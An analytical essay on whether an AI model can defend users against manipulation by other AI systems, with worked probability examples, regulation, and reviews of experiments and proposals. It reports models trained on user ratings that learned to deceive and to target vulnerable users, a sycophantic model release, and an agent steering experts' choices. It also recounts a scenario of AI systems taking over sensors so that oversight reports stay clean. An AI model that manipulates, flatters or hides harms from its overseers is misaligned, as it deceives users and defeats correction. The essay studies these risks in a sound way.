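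To measure harm, we would ask whether the person would have been better off without the influence, which requires a baseline. If the baseline is the user's state before the conversation, every change counts as harm, even learning something from the news. Some researchers instead use the "natural shift", an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues, one of whom helped develop this approach, point out that it depends on an unstated value judgment. Without a recommender system, which picks what people see on a platform, some users might drift left or right or become more polarized, and it isn't obvious why that should be the standard. We would also have to decide what "without" means, since it could mean random posts, the newest posts, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all.

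Harm may not belong in the definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He probably does her a great deal of good, although an honest method would have been better. If the definition doesn't require harm, an assistant ordered to stop manipulation must stop Irving. Adding harm to the definition would require the assistant to judge what is good for its user before it could issue any warning.

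### Definitions by outcome

All these definitions depend at least partly on how the influence works or where it comes from. We could instead look only at what the user ends up believing.

Let b be how strongly the user believes some claim before a message, b′ how strongly she believes it afterwards, and b\* how strongly she would believe it after idealized deliberation. A message is then manipulative if

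|b′ − b\*| > |b − b\*|

Under this definition, manipulation moves a person further from her considered view, b\*. The definition is attractive because it also covers tactics that nobody has thought of yet. However, nobody can observe b\*, so a defender would have to estimate it.

The definition has other problems even if someone could supply b\*. It would count a friend's honest mistake about a figure as manipulation, but not a lie that happens to push the user toward the truth. We could also require that the sender used a bad method, but then we would again need to define bad methods. On moral questions, b\* may not be a single number. If the order in which the user meets the arguments affects what she concludes, two equally careful rounds of deliberation could lead her to different conclusions. The correspondent in case C could then steer her to whichever one it preferred, and its defenders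 could say that it had only helped her reach a conclusion she might have reached anyway through careful thought.

Under another outcome definition, an influence is manipulative if the user would reject it once she was fully informed. The definition works well in case A, where the user would probably reject the adviser's recommendation if she learned that the adviser's owner earned more from that fund. We can partly test it by giving people the information and seeing how they react. Carroll and colleagues discuss something similar for recommender systems. Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend there next month, and a platform could ask people after a change whether they approve of it.

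If the user learns everything relevant about the housing tax, this is roughly idealized deliberation again. If she learns only how the sender works, the result depends on her attitude toward the sender. A loyal partisan might reject anything from the other party's bot, including a true report that her own candidate took bribes.

Whether the user approves may also depend on when she is asked. Before the first letter in case C, she might have refused to write to a system that picks the most persuasive of many drafts. Six months later, she might know all about its methods and be grateful for the letters. Either a good teacher or a good manipulator could produce that gratitude.

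### The housing tax in numbers

A small calculation for case B shows how far true statements can mislead. Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether the housing tax would do more harm than good. Five support the claim that it would, and five count against it. Each supporting fact doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each opposing fact halves them. The user starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1.

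If she reads all ten facts, the odds are 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, so she stays at 50 percent. The campaign bot sends her only the five supporting facts. If she treats them as if nobody had selected them, her odds become 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. That is her only error, since every sentence she reads is true and she weighs each one correctly.

Real people seem to change their beliefs much less than this, judging by Costello and colleagues' experiment with accurate arguments. The calculation describes an idealized reader, but it shows that such a reader can end up badly mistaken without any lie, bias or emotional appeal.

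She could correct the error herself if she knew that the bot sends every fact on its side and that ten facts exist. She would infer that the other five count against the claim and return to 50 percent. She can't do this if she doesn't know how many facts exist, because the bot's five messages would look the same whatever the total. She should be at 8 to 1, or 89 percent, if there are seven facts, and at 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1 percent, if there are twenty.

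So the assistant might report what the bot left out. If it supplies only one of the five missing facts, the user is still at 94 percent. If it supplies three, she is at 80 percent, and if it supplies all five, she is back at 50 percent. Supplying some of the facts therefore helps, but most of the benefit comes from the last few.

The assistant also has to decide which of the facts the bot left out are relevant. In the calculation, a fact is relevant if it changes the odds, so the assistant must already have a view on how each fact bears on the tax. If it is unsure about three more facts that might count against the bot's claim, includes them all, and the user gives them the same weight as the others, she ends up at 11 percent instead of 50. Deciding what is relevant therefore gives the assistant much the same power over her vote that the bot had.

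Facts can also overlap. If the bot splits one survey into three findings that each seem to double the user's odds, and she treats them as independent, her odds go up by a factor of eight instead of two. A fact's relevance to a vote also depends on what the user cares about. A fall in landlords' incomes, for example, may matter a lot to one voter and not at all to another.

Reporting omissions still seems worthwhile where people broadly agree on what is relevant. In case A, for example, hardly anyone would dispute that an investor should hear about the fees. Such reports are least reliable on contested questions, which are the ones campaigns fight over.

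A campaign might argue that selection can't be manipulation because every message leaves something out. Some defenders of nudges argue similarly that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival out the door.

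However, presenting only some of the facts can be fair. A lawyer who presents only her client's side does nothing wrong, because the opposing lawyer presents the other side and the jury hears all ten facts. Similarly, the campaign bot's fairness to the user may depend on whether she also hears from the Yes campaign. An assistant that judged each message on its own would miss what the user hears from other sources.

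### Rules already in force

Lawmakers have had to choose a definition despite these difficulties. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

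The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* offer a description that combines parts of several philosophical accounts. According to the guidelines, manipulation mostly involves covert techniques that lead people to decisions they might not have made if they had been fully aware of what was influencing them. It often exploits biases or weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. Persuasion, by contrast, is open about the system's objectives and provides relevant and accurate information. Because many of these features are only "often" present, the description is closer to a list of symptoms than to a definition. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also notes on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding.

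The European Commission reads the ban broadly in some respects, applying it to techniques that people notice but can't resist and to manipulation that no human intended. Its guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for the point that a system can learn manipulation from its training data. They also adopt a principle from consumer law that accurate information can mislead, so showing that the campaign bot's facts are true isn't a sufficient defense. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, which suits a mass mailing better than a letter selected for one reader. If the average is too hard to assess, they may consider a particular individual.

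The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban a great deal. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because its users are unlikely to come to significant harm. A large enough loss in case A might meet the threshold, but one changed vote or a new opinion about ethics probably would not. The European Commission also says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. That is sensible for a law that punishes companies, but it leaves users with much less protection than they might want from manipulation.

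Authorities have had little chance to work out the details in practice, because the enforcement rules began to apply only in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need yet to change the list of banned practices and noted that they had few concrete cases to judge by. An amendment has since added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, and left the existing ones in place.

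AI companies have also written rules for their own models. In *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith tell the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. They also rule out creating false impressions by selectively framing true statements, which is close to case B. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that something has probably gone wrong if the model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

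The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis. OpenAI cautions that its models don't yet fully follow the document. It has since revised the document, including in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

These rules are for the speaker. A model can consider, at least to some extent, why it is choosing a sentence and whether it would admit the reason, but the defending assistant has to judge a stranger's sentence without knowing the stranger's reasons. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can also ignore the rules.

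The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a category for harmful manipulation, which covers models powerful enough at changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings to cause severe harm if misused. Researchers can investigate this by measuring a model's average effect on many people, but the assistant can't use that average to judge whether a particular letter is manipulative.

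### The definitions applied to the three cases

The table applies each definition to the fund adviser (A), the campaign bot (B) and the correspondent (C). It assumes that the bot and the correspondent say only true things.

| Manipulation is... | The assistant must know | A | B | C | Wrongly condemns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses deliberation entirely | Whether the user deliberated | Missed | Missed | Missed | Very little |
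| Any non-rational influence | Which appeals are rational | Caught if it plays on fear or greed | Missed | Missed if the arguments are sound | Graphic health warnings |
| Hidden influence | What the user is aware of | Caught | Caught, unless the bot discloses its selection | Caught, unless the user knows how it picks letters | Harmless nudges, such as fruit at eye level |
| Trickery | Which beliefs, emotions and attention are faulty | Caught | Caught if the assistant knows which facts matter | Unclear | Honest mistakes, on some versions |
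| Pressure short of coercion | What it costs the user to refuse | Missed | Missed | Missed | A friend's sincere disappointment |
| Inducing a mistake | What counts as a mistake | Caught | Caught if overconfidence counts | Unclear | Honest mistakes, unless intent is required |
| Disregard for the user's reasons | How the sender chose the message | Caught | Caught | Caught | Good arguments that an optimizer happened to pick |
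| Misrepresenting facts or appealing to biases | The facts, and which biases are in play | Caught if it misstates fees or returns | Mostly missed | Missed | Useful rules of thumb |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | The sender's training and plans, the user's awareness, a baseline for harm | Caught | Caught only if the changed vote is a harm | Caught only if the changed values are a harm | Little |
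| Moving the user away from idealized deliberation | Where that deliberation would end | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Honest mistakes |
| Influence the user would reject if fully informed | What she would say, and when to ask her | Caught | Probably caught | Depends on when she answers | Unwelcome truths |
| What Article 5 bans | Technique, impairment and significant harm | Caught if the loss is large | Probably missed | Probably missed | Little |

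Most of the definitions work in case A, where the user has a clear goal and the adviser is working against it. Case C is much harder. The only definitions in the table that clearly cover it depend on how the correspondent picks its letters or on what the user knows about its method. The text of the letters doesn't contain this information, and the correspondent could avoid meeting the hidden-influence definition by explaining its method in the first letter.

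### Learning the concept from examples

Perhaps the assistant doesn't need a definition. People recognized guilt trips long before philosophers tried to define manipulation, and some philosophers think that no exact definition exists. Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation is linked to deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself. Shlomo Cohen likewise treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If they are right, we should expect the failures in the table, and those failures don't show that the assistant's task is impossible. The assistant could learn from many clear examples, as people do.

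This is a strong reply, and existing systems give it some support. Smith and colleagues built a prototype that labels a chatbot's messages using a list of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. One person who tried it felt the chatbot was pushing them but couldn't tell how until they saw the labels. The assistant that Wachowiak and colleagues tested was an ordinary language model with a prompt, and it still protected many people from the dishonest broker.

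The assistant could even avoid the word "manipulation". Anne Barnhill argues that for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying what people object to in an influence and asking whether it is a problem. The warning "This adviser earns more if you pick this fund" is useful under any definition of manipulation.

Learned judgment makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. In a hiring scenario, Wachowiak and colleagues' assistant too often mistook an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. More examples of honest advice might fix that.

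The reply is weakest when an attacker chooses the new cases. Suppose an assistant has learned to recognize 99 percent of manipulative messages, and its errors are independent. An attacker that writes 12 drafts has about an 11 percent chance of getting at least one through. An attacker that writes 1,000 can expect to get about ten through. If it can test its drafts on a copy of the assistant, it can find those ten and send only the most persuasive one, so the user receives a message that the assistant fails to recognize as manipulative, despite its 99 percent accuracy.

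People usually extend a concept to new cases slowly. Someone has to notice a new tactic, compare experiences with others and persuade them that it deserves a name, as happened with "gaslighting" and "negging". An AI attacker can switch tactics long before that. It may also use letters like those in case C, which contain no lies, threats or flattery and resemble good teaching more than any familiar kind of manipulation. People would disagree about how to label such letters, so adding them to the assistant's examples would teach it the opinion of whoever labelled them.

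## Why a defending assistant is hard to train and check

Whether an assistant learns from examples or from practice, somebody has to grade its work, and training makes whatever behavior earns a high grade more common. It is much harder to find a good way to grade a defending assistant than an attacker. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) uses an election to explain why.

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can find out by trial and error which arguments work. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano argues that the friend can't rely on trial and error, because nothing Bob does on election day shows whether the advice was good. Experience still helps, but the friend has to understand what to learn from it and why the advice should be good.

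Christiano lists several pairs of goals like this, such as improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life. The pair that matters most here is persuading someone versus helping them figure out what is true, and he thanks Dai for making that example clear.

Training favours persuasion partly because it needs a score for each of many thousands of attempts. The system writes a reply, the developers score it, and they adjust the system so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Hackenburg and colleagues could train their reward model because they had measured how far people's opinions moved, but they could not have measured whether the new opinions were wiser. (This is Dai's point about attackers and defenders again, applied to training.)

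Developers who want an assistant to help people find the truth usually end up scoring something that users say or do. Persuasion is a good way to change what people say and do, so an assistant can learn to persuade even if its developers only wanted it to be helpful.

### The user's approval

The easiest way to grade a defending assistant is to ask the user, who can click thumbs up or thumbs down after a conversation or say how well protected she feels. Her answer depends partly on how useful the assistant was and partly on how it came across.

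Suppose her rating of a reply is the sum of two independent parts, usefulness and charm. Both follow a bell curve across drafts, with a standard deviation of 1 for usefulness and 2 for charm, since charm is easier to notice. If developers select the draft she would rate highest out of 12, her rating rises by about 3.6 points on average, of which 0.7 points are usefulness and 2.9 are charm. Approval therefore has some value as a grade, because selecting for it makes replies somewhat more useful. But ratings can rise while protection gets worse if charm comes at the expense of usefulness, as it does when an assistant keeps quiet about a correspondent whom the user likes.

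Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-authors tested an extreme version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so most spot checks would have found nothing wrong. More safety training, or a second AI model that filtered out bad replies, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, so the results are better evidence of what training on ratings rewards than of how much harm such training would do.

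OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic. A sycophantic model gives answers that it predicts the user wants to hear instead of accurate ones (The Scholarly Kitchen, *When Your AI Knows You Too Well*, 2026). OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released the update.

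Newer evidence suggests that people often don't notice when an AI system serves them badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's employees, who took no part in the bargaining. In two of the four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 out of 7 with the weaker agent and 4.05 with the stronger one. A user with a weak defending assistant might be just as content as one with a strong assistant. The comparison is loose, because the employees saw only the finished deals, whereas a user reads the attacker's messages herself.

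Asking users how confident they are would not help much either. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When the researchers showed people deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence in their answers nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

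### Later regret

Developers could instead wait a month or a year and ask the user whether she regrets what she did. This works best when the consequences are visible by then, as in case A, where she will have seen the fund's fees.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* gives some support for waiting. The researchers searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably at the time, but gave worse ratings than usual when they seemed to have acted on the model's value judgments or carried out actions it had scripted. However, users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them kept giving good ratings.

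That exception is a serious problem for using regret to grade the assistant, because people can only regret mistakes they recognize. Regret is also slow, and if it takes a year to arrive, the assistant will always be training against last year's attackers.

Regret becomes even harder to interpret if the attacker has changed the user's values. Suppose a religious movement's AI writes to a user and converts her. Before conversion, she rated being converted at 2 out of 10 and remaining unconverted at 8. After conversion, she rates being converted at 9.

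If the developers grade the assistant by what the user thinks afterwards, it scores 9 for letting the conversion happen but only 8 for preventing it, because she then keeps her old values and rating. Training would therefore push the assistant to let the movement's letters through, and perhaps to help write them.

If they grade it by what she thought at the start, conversion scores 2 and the assistant learns to prevent it. That seems right for her, but the same rule would make the assistant protect a slave owner from abolitionist arguments. He might rate his present life at 8 and a future in which he becomes an abolitionist at 2, then rate his new life at 9 once he has changed his mind. Since both people give the same ratings, no formula that uses only the ratings can forbid the conversion and allow the moral improvement.

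A compromise between the two selves doesn't solve this. Suppose the converted user rates her old life at 1, and the developers give her earlier self a weight of w and her later self a weight of 1 − w. Conversion then gets the better grade if

2w + 9(1 − w) > 8w + 1(1 − w)

which is true whenever w is below about 57 percent. With equal weights, the assistant should let her be converted. An attacker can also raise the threshold by producing more fervent converts. If they rate their new life at 10 and their old one at 0, conversion wins for any w below 62.5 percent.

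*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and co-authors, 2024) studies the general problem. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, as the user's ratings do here. Most alignment methods assume that a person's reward function never changes. The paper lets it change over time, partly because of what the AI system does, and shows that methods which ignore such changes can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

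The paper then compares eight ways of taking the changes into account, including grading by the initial reward function and by the final one. Each either still encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious ones requires every version of the person to consider the outcome at least as good as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Because this includes the person before any change, it would let the user veto her conversion in advance, but also let the slave owner veto his reform.

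Carroll, Foote and co-authors also consider systems that plan only a short way ahead, which have less incentive to change people gradually. That restriction may be sensible for a chatbot, but it would be a poor fit for an assistant dealing with a correspondent who plans over months.

An assistant that always sides with the user's earlier self causes value lock-in, where her present values are fixed so that later argument can't change them. According to MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, the researcher Michael Schrage similarly argues that a workplace AI agent perfectly aligned to what you wanted yesterday can keep you from becoming the person you are choosing to be. A user could soften the problem by telling her assistant in advance which kinds of change she would welcome, but she can't assess arguments she hasn't heard yet.

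### Expert labels and known answers

If users are unreliable judges, developers could pay psychologists or fact-checkers to read the conversations and label the manipulative messages. Their labels would record whether a message looks manipulative to a trained reader, which is useful for catching guilt trips and false claims but much less useful when the problem is how the sender chose the message.

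Experts may also be easier to influence than they think. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, cites evidence that manipulated prices swayed estate agents as much as students, though the agents largely denied being influenced. An expert who labels letters from a superhuman persuader has to read them, and could be persuaded without noticing.

Developers can also ask experts to grade the assistant's reasons instead of its verdicts. If the assistant writes "this adviser recommended the fund with the highest fee and didn't mention the fee", an expert can check both parts. On harder questions, though, the assistant would learn to give whatever reasons convince experts, so training would still reward persuasion, even if experts are harder to persuade than most people.

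Questions with known answers avoid many of these problems. In case A, for example, developers can count how many people choose the right fund with and without the assistant. The grade comes quickly and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the assistant.

Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* reports on three experiments that measured the effect of AI advice in much this way. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. People with an AI assistant scored 25 points higher than people without one when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. On these figures, an assistant improves the average score if it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. But an attacker will look for the questions that the assistant gets wrong, where users would do better without help.

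This grade also rewards the assistant for getting people to the right answer by any means, so a skilled manipulator that was usually right would get excellent grades. An assistant that frightens users away from the high-fee fund scores as well as one that explains the fee, and may score better. On a question whose answer nobody knows, the same skill at manipulation would move users toward whatever the assistant happened to believe.

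### Messages from an AI trained to manipulate

Researchers could also produce manipulative messages on purpose by training an AI system to mislead people. They would know where the messages came from, so they wouldn't have to rely on anyone to spot them, and users often fail to flag manipulation. But researchers can't simply label everything the system writes as manipulative, because it will also use true facts, clear sentences and good arguments. An assistant trained on those labels would learn to distrust facts, clear writing and good arguments as well.

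Tom Davidson (2022), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?*, proposes a way to sort the good techniques from the bad ones. It works roughly like this:

1. In a secure environment, developers train a persuader to convince people of statements that the developers already know to be true or false. It is free to manipulate people if that works.
2. A second AI system, the analyser, searches the conversations for techniques and describes each one clearly enough for a person to check whether a text contains it.
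3. A more limited system, the detector, learns to recognize those techniques.
4. The persuader trains again, this time on people who have the detector's help, so it has to look for techniques that the detector doesn't know. The developers repeat the process until it stops finding any.

Developers would do this for every new generation of models, releasing the detector but never the persuader. An ordinary model that tried to manipulate users would then have to invent, on the spot, a technique that a similar model had searched for and failed to find.

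To sort techniques, Davidson calls one symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. Suppose, for example, that a confident tone makes 15 percent more people accept a true statement and 14 percent more accept a false one, while a calculation that readers can check makes 20 percent more accept a true statement and 5 percent more accept a false one. The tone is symmetric and the calculation is asymmetric, so the detector would warn people about the tone and count the calculation in the sender's favour. Developers can sort techniques this way without defining manipulation, since they need only a list of true and false statements and enough people to test them on.

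Davidson expects the persuader to adapt in a partly useful way. Once the detector treats checkable calculations as a sign of honesty, the persuader will use them to defend true statements, and will write something that only looks like a checkable calculation when defending false ones. The result depends on whether the persuader gets better at faking these calculations than the detector gets at spotting the fakes.

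The detector could also give users statistics, such as "this technique is three times as common in arguments for false conclusions as in arguments for true ones". How useful this warning is depends on how common false conclusions are. If half of the conclusions a user encounters are false, the warning raises the probability that a conclusion is false from 50 to 75 percent. If only one in twenty is false, the probability rises from 5 to about 14 percent, so most arguments that trigger the warning will have true conclusions.

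Checking the system also takes effort. Davidson suggests that people randomly select 100 cases in which one AI system accuses another of manipulation, and use whatever resources are needed to find out which was right. A sample of 100 has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one example of something that happens 1 percent of the time, but about a 10 percent chance if it happens 0.1 percent of the time. Davidson notes that an AI system that deceives people only rarely, when the stakes are high, would probably escape detection.

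Davidson acknowledges other limits. Some techniques may be too complicated for people to understand, or may work only in situations that the developers didn't test. A misaligned persuader might hold back its best techniques, and a leaked list of techniques would help anyone who wanted to manipulate people. The detector would also miss a chatbot that merely avoids saying anything good about a group it wants to undermine, because no single message would look wrong. Davidson guesses that the approach might let people supervise AI systems trained with 100 times more effective computation than they otherwise could, but he doubts that it would work for superintelligent ones. He thinks it is worth trying as one defence among several, but admits that it may have little benefit.

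For the user who asked for protection, a more important limit is that the symmetry test only works on statements the developers know to be true or false, so it can't cover questions with no agreed answer. The developers could include "This fund charges 3 percent", but to include "The housing tax would do more harm than good" or "morality means following universal rules", they would first have to settle the dispute themselves.

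They could hope that what the detector learns from settled questions carries over to open ones. Some of it probably would, since a false deadline is suspicious whatever the subject. But a technique can be misleading on one kind of question and relevant on another. A vivid account of one family's eviction distracts from the question of how much average rents rose, but it may be just what the voter needs to hear when deciding how much evictions matter.

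Symmetric techniques aren't necessarily unfair, either. Clear writing helps people defend both true and false claims, and long lists of factual claims may well do the same, judging by contests between AI systems and human experts. An assistant that warned about every symmetric technique would warn about a lot of good journalism. It would do better to tell the user that the technique isn't evidence for or against the claim, though this is a more modest service than protecting them from manipulation.

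### An experiment with professional analysts

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested a case in which the question has no agreed answer, the sender argues honestly, and the person it influences is an expert. In their experiment, 50 professional analysts used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and then recommend whether to expand the programme. Each of the four decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour.

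The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions gave the agent its side and told it to be honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports that the analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time on the four decisions about method. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Agreement ranged from 81 percent on which farms to include to 92 percent on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. When analysts had taken a side before the agent argued for its own, they switched in 60 percent of cases where it disagreed with them and in only 6 percent where it agreed.

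When Herdağdelen and colleagues afterwards asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 52 percent of those who completed the closing questionnaire considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced this group about as much as it influenced the analysts who gave it more of the credit, so asking analysts whose recommendation it was revealed very little about where it came from.

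The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the sides the agent was assigned on the method decisions were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The agent may have influenced the analysts' conclusions mainly by influencing their choice of method.

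There are good reasons not to read too much into the 86 percent. The researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences strong so that they could measure their influence, and they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. TecnoAndroid also points out that accepting a convincing argument for a sensible method doesn't mean giving up one's own judgment. The analysts may even have had reason to trust the agent. Only 3 of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of another 11 analysts who chose to work without AI. (That smaller group had less experience, so the agent can't take all the credit.)

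But someone with an interest in the outcome could choose the agent's side instead of leaving it to a coin flip. If the company that sells the advisory programme also supplied the agent, it could choose the four sides that make the programme look best, and the agent could still be honest throughout. Satisfied analysts would rate it well and might never find anything to regret. An expert reviewer would find the methods defensible, and there would be no right answer to check against. The researchers could see the influence in the experiment because they had assigned the agent's side at random and could compare many analysts. A defending assistant can't randomize what a stranger's AI argues for. Even if it could, it would be measuring how much the AI influences people, and good teachers also influence people a lot.

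The defending assistant also has its own preferences, whether or not anyone chose them. If it tends to find arguments for the housing tax more suspicious than arguments against it, its warnings may lead many users to the same view, and some of them will think they reached it themselves.

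## Whether an equally capable defender can recognize an attack

Grading would matter less if the skill an attacker relies on could also give the assistant most of what it needs. To choose a message, an attacker has to predict how it will affect the user. An assistant that predicts equally well could make the same prediction and tell her about it before she reads the message. Christiano proposed roughly this in 2021, in a discussion with Dai under Christiano's short story about how AI could go wrong.

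In the story, people let AI systems run factories, investments and armies that nobody understands any more, and they judge these systems by whether anything bad shows up in the reports. Eventually the systems take over the sensors, so the reports stay perfect while people lose control. Dai asked why people in this world hadn't gone collectively insane long before that, with nations, political factions and individuals all using AI-powered propaganda on each other. Christiano replied that the AI in the story was still aligned enough to defend people, so most of them never encountered such material.

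Dai wanted to know how, unless people cut themselves off from outsiders. Christiano answered that automated systems would usually look at a message before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. (He considered this filtering the smaller part of his answer, which also included deposits and legal liability for senders.)

### The parity argument

An attacker looks for a message m that makes P(X | m, h) high, where X is the action it wants from the user. Christiano argues that a similarly smart assistant can also see that this probability is high. If it is high for a reason the user wouldn't endorse, the assistant can hold the message back, explain the problem or tell her to be careful. The argument assumes capability parity, meaning the assistant is as capable as the attacker and knows as much.

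Christiano concludes that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. The clearest example is an attacker that writes many messages and sends the one it predicts will work best, as the correspondent in case C does. A defender that predicts equally well will expect the same effect when it reads that message.

In case A, suppose the adviser bot predicts that telling the user "only a few places are left" will raise her chance of buying the high-fee fund from 30 to 50 percent. An equally capable assistant predicts the same increase. It also knows that the number of places left has nothing to do with fees or returns, so it can tell the user that the sentence will probably sway her and that it shouldn't. Christiano would have the assistant explain the error when a message leads the user to a false conclusion, and help her carry out whatever policy on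 threats she prefers when a message threatens her.

An assistant as capable as the attacker can use the attacker's own measure of success as a warning sign. This is a serious reply to Dai's original post, which argued that attackers can check their success and defenders can't.

But the assistant has to do more than predict a message's effect. "Your candidate took bribes" might also change the user's vote by 20 percentage points, and she would want to read it if it were true. Unlike the attacker, the assistant has to know whether the message works for a good reason. So Christiano's claim is most convincing for an attacker that deliberately looks for the user's mistakes. An attacker that keeps whatever works may send a manipulative message without knowing it is manipulative, and the assistant would then need a skill that the attacker lacks.

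Christiano's main caveat is that the defender "occupies the position of the interior", meaning it has to guard every weak point while the attacker needs to find only one. He thinks defenders have advantages that partly make up for this; for example, attackers usually can't force anyone to read their messages.

### Why the attacker can't steer the assistant's estimate

Dai asked how the assistant would work out how far a message takes someone from idealized deliberation. Christiano replied with a simple case that involves three quantities:

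- X is the judgement that the user would reach by idealized deliberation. (It is no longer the action that the attacker wants.)
- X′ is the judgement that she actually reaches, after reading messages and talking to people.
- X″ is the assistant's best estimate of X after it has seen X′. The assistant acts on this estimate.

Nobody can observe X, so the assistant has to infer it from X′. The attacker sends a message M to distort X′ and hopes that X″ will follow. Christiano says it is easy to derive that this can't work if the assistant knows what the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent M. He didn't write out the derivation, but it is short.

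Whether an equally capable defender can recognize an attack depends on the rule that today's best estimate equals the average estimate one expects to have tomorrow. Anyone who can predict which way their estimate will move should therefore move it now. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30 percent but expects tomorrow's forecast to be 40 percent on average, she should raise today's forecast to 40 percent.

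Let I be everything the attacker knows when it chooses M, and let E(X | I) be the average value of X given that knowledge.

1. The attacker chose M using only I, which the assistant also knows. M therefore tells the assistant nothing new about X, so E(X | I, M) = E(X | I).
2. Once the user has reacted, the assistant's estimate is X″ = E(X | I, M, X′).
3. By the rule, the average of X″ over all the ways she might react equals the estimate before she reacted. So E(X″ | I, M) = E(X | I).

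The right-hand side of the last equation doesn't contain M, so every message leads to the same average estimate. The user's reaction may still raise or lower X″, but the attacker can't predict which.

To apply this to the housing tax in case B, suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to oppose or support the tax on reflection, and that her actual opinion matches her considered one 80 percent of the time. The campaign bot then sends her a message. Afterward, she opposes the tax 95 percent of the time if she would oppose it on reflection, and 70 percent of the time if she would support it on reflection. A naive assistant ignores the message and trusts her opinion as much as before, while an assistant at parity knows how the message changed the odds.

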